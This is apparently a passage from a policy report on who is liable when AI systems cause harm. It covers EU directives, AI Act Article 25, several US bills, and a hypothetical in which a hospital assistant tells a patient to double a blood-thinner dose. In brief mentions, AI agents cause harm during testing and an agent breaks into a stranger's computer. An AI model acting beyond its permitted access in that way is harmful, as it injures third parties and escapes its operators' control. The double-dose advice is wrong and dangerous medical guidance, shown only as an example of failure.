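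The directive also helps with evidence that lies beyond the victim's accountability horizon. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. But a court order can't recover information that nobody recorded, such as which version of a model gave an answer.

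The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so the invented user who borrowed money after an assistant praised a weak business plan would have no claim under it. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for that product.

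A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who had to prove fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Product liability fits those incidents poorly because a company may not yet have put the product on the market.

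### When a customer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that apply before anyone is hurt. For high-risk systems, most of them fall on the provider, which is normally the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage risks, test the system and keep technical documentation. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

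- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can agree to divide the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The original provider could put this in its standard terms, and customers who ignored it would take on a provider's duties without a right to the original provider's help.

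Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, tools or services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties. This would give RobotCorp and similar companies a legal basis for requesting some of what they lacked, if their systems were high-risk.

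People who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence don't need such an agreement, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. It is hard to see how the requirement would work for a model that anyone can download, since its developer may not know who its customers are.

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties, including those in Article 25, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The start date moves from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, a company that needs information from its supplier has to negotiate for it.

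### American proposals in December 2026

No federal law yet settles whether the developer or the user of an AI system is liable for the harm it causes. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that there are few precedents and that responsibility is harder to assign because both parties shape a model's behaviour. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that those laws might not be strong enough.

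The SAFE AI Act would change this most. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Boyle* protects a contractor when an official has approved the feature that hurt someone, whereas this draft could make a developer liable for behaviour that nobody had approved or even considered.

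That difference matters for trained models, because their developers can't list everything the models might do. But the draft is a long way from helping anyone, since it has one Republican sponsor and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Jacobs emphasised civil penalties when the sponsors released their outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Penalties can deter a developer, but they normally go to the government, so a victim needs the separate liability rule to recover anything.

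Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Under the AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, a claimant could win by showing that the developer had failed to take reasonable care over the design.

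State legislators have made conflicting proposals. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Publishing a protocol would then help protect a developer, even though it doesn't show that the protocol is any good. The bill went to the state senate's Assignments committee in February.

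The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, proposes a model state bill that would treat a frontier developer as the manufacturer of its AI model unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. The bill would also void contracts that pass the developer's liability on to its business customers. The institute's second model bill, on catastrophic harm, would bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model had acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design.

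### A missed dose

Suppose a hospital wants an assistant to answer discharged patients' questions. The hospital's specification covers appointments, diet and exercise, and requires the assistant to pass any message about a symptom to a nurse. A vendor fine-tunes another company's general-purpose model on 4,000 answers that the hospital has approved, and the resulting assistant passes every test.

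The specification doesn't mention medicines. One night, a patient asks the assistant what to do about a missed dose of a blood thinner. She has no symptoms, so the assistant doesn't pass her message to a nurse. It tells her to take a double dose the next day, and she has a serious bleed.

Under the EU directive, she could try to claim against all three organisations:

| Organisation | Basis for the claim | Its best answer |
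|---|---|---|
| Hospital | It had the assistant designed and put it into service | It was only a customer, not a manufacturer |
| Vendor | It built the assistant | It followed the hospital's instructions |
| Model developer | Its model is a component of the assistant | The vendor's fine-tuning created the defect |

A court might reject the hospital's answer, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who has a product designed or manufactured. That could cover a hospital that wrote the specification.

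The vendor's answer is weak. If the vendor made the finished product, it can't use the defence for component makers. If the hospital counts as the manufacturer and the vendor as a component maker, the vendor still has to point to an instruction from the hospital, which gave none about medicines. Patients predictably ask hospitals about their pills, so a court would probably find the assistant defective whatever its specification covered.

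The model developer may have the best defence, and investigators could test it by asking the original model and the fine-tuned one the same question 100 times each. If only the fine-tuned model recommended a double dose, the vendor's work would be the likely cause. The test would require the exact versions of both models and the prompts and settings in use that night.

In the United States, *Spearin* would probably not help the vendor recover its losses from the hospital, because the specification described results. The vendor would have a better argument if one of the hospital's approved answers had told patients who missed a day's exercises to do twice as many the next day. The model might have learned to apply that advice to pills, and the hospital had supplied it as part of the method. *Boyle* would not help a vendor that supplied a private hospital. Even at a military hospital, the vendor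 would be in the same position as the air-conditioner manufacturer, because no official had considered advice about medicines.

The patient would have to rely mainly on state law. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer better than an assistant that gives its own user bad advice.

The missing line in the specification could also matter under the AI Act, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. An assistant intended to advise on medicines might count as a medical device and so be high-risk, while one intended for appointments, diet and exercise might not. The omission that hurt the patient could therefore also have kept the assistant outside rules requiring more testing. If the hospital later decided to use the assistant for advice about medicines, the hospital itself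 could become the provider.

### Paying afterwards and checking beforehand

A right to compensation would not have told the hospital, before launch, that its assistant gave dangerous advice. It does give companies a reason to test, but splitting the work can weaken that reason. Suppose a broader test would cost €20,000 and reduce the chance of a €2 million award from 3% to 1%. The expected saving is

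$$(0.03 - 0.01) \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 40{,}000$$

so a single company that expected to pay the whole award would run the test. If three organisations each expected to pay a third, each would save about €13,300, and none would buy the test alone. They could share the cost, but one of them would have to suggest it. Liability may also fall on an organisation that can't run the right test. The hospital can ask the assistant questions, but it can't inspect how the model's developer trained it.

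Some of the American bills would add checks before release. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the rival MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three bills concern frontier models. An evaluator who examined the general-purpose model before the vendor fine-tuned it could not have found a fault that the fine-tuning introduced.

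The hospital could have added one sentence to its specification telling the assistant to pass every question outside the listed subjects to a nurse. Testers could then have tested this instruction with questions about medicines, parking or anything else the hospital had left out. If the assistant had still advised a double dose, the vendor would clearly have failed to meet the specification. However, the hospital would have had to pay for more of its nurses' time.
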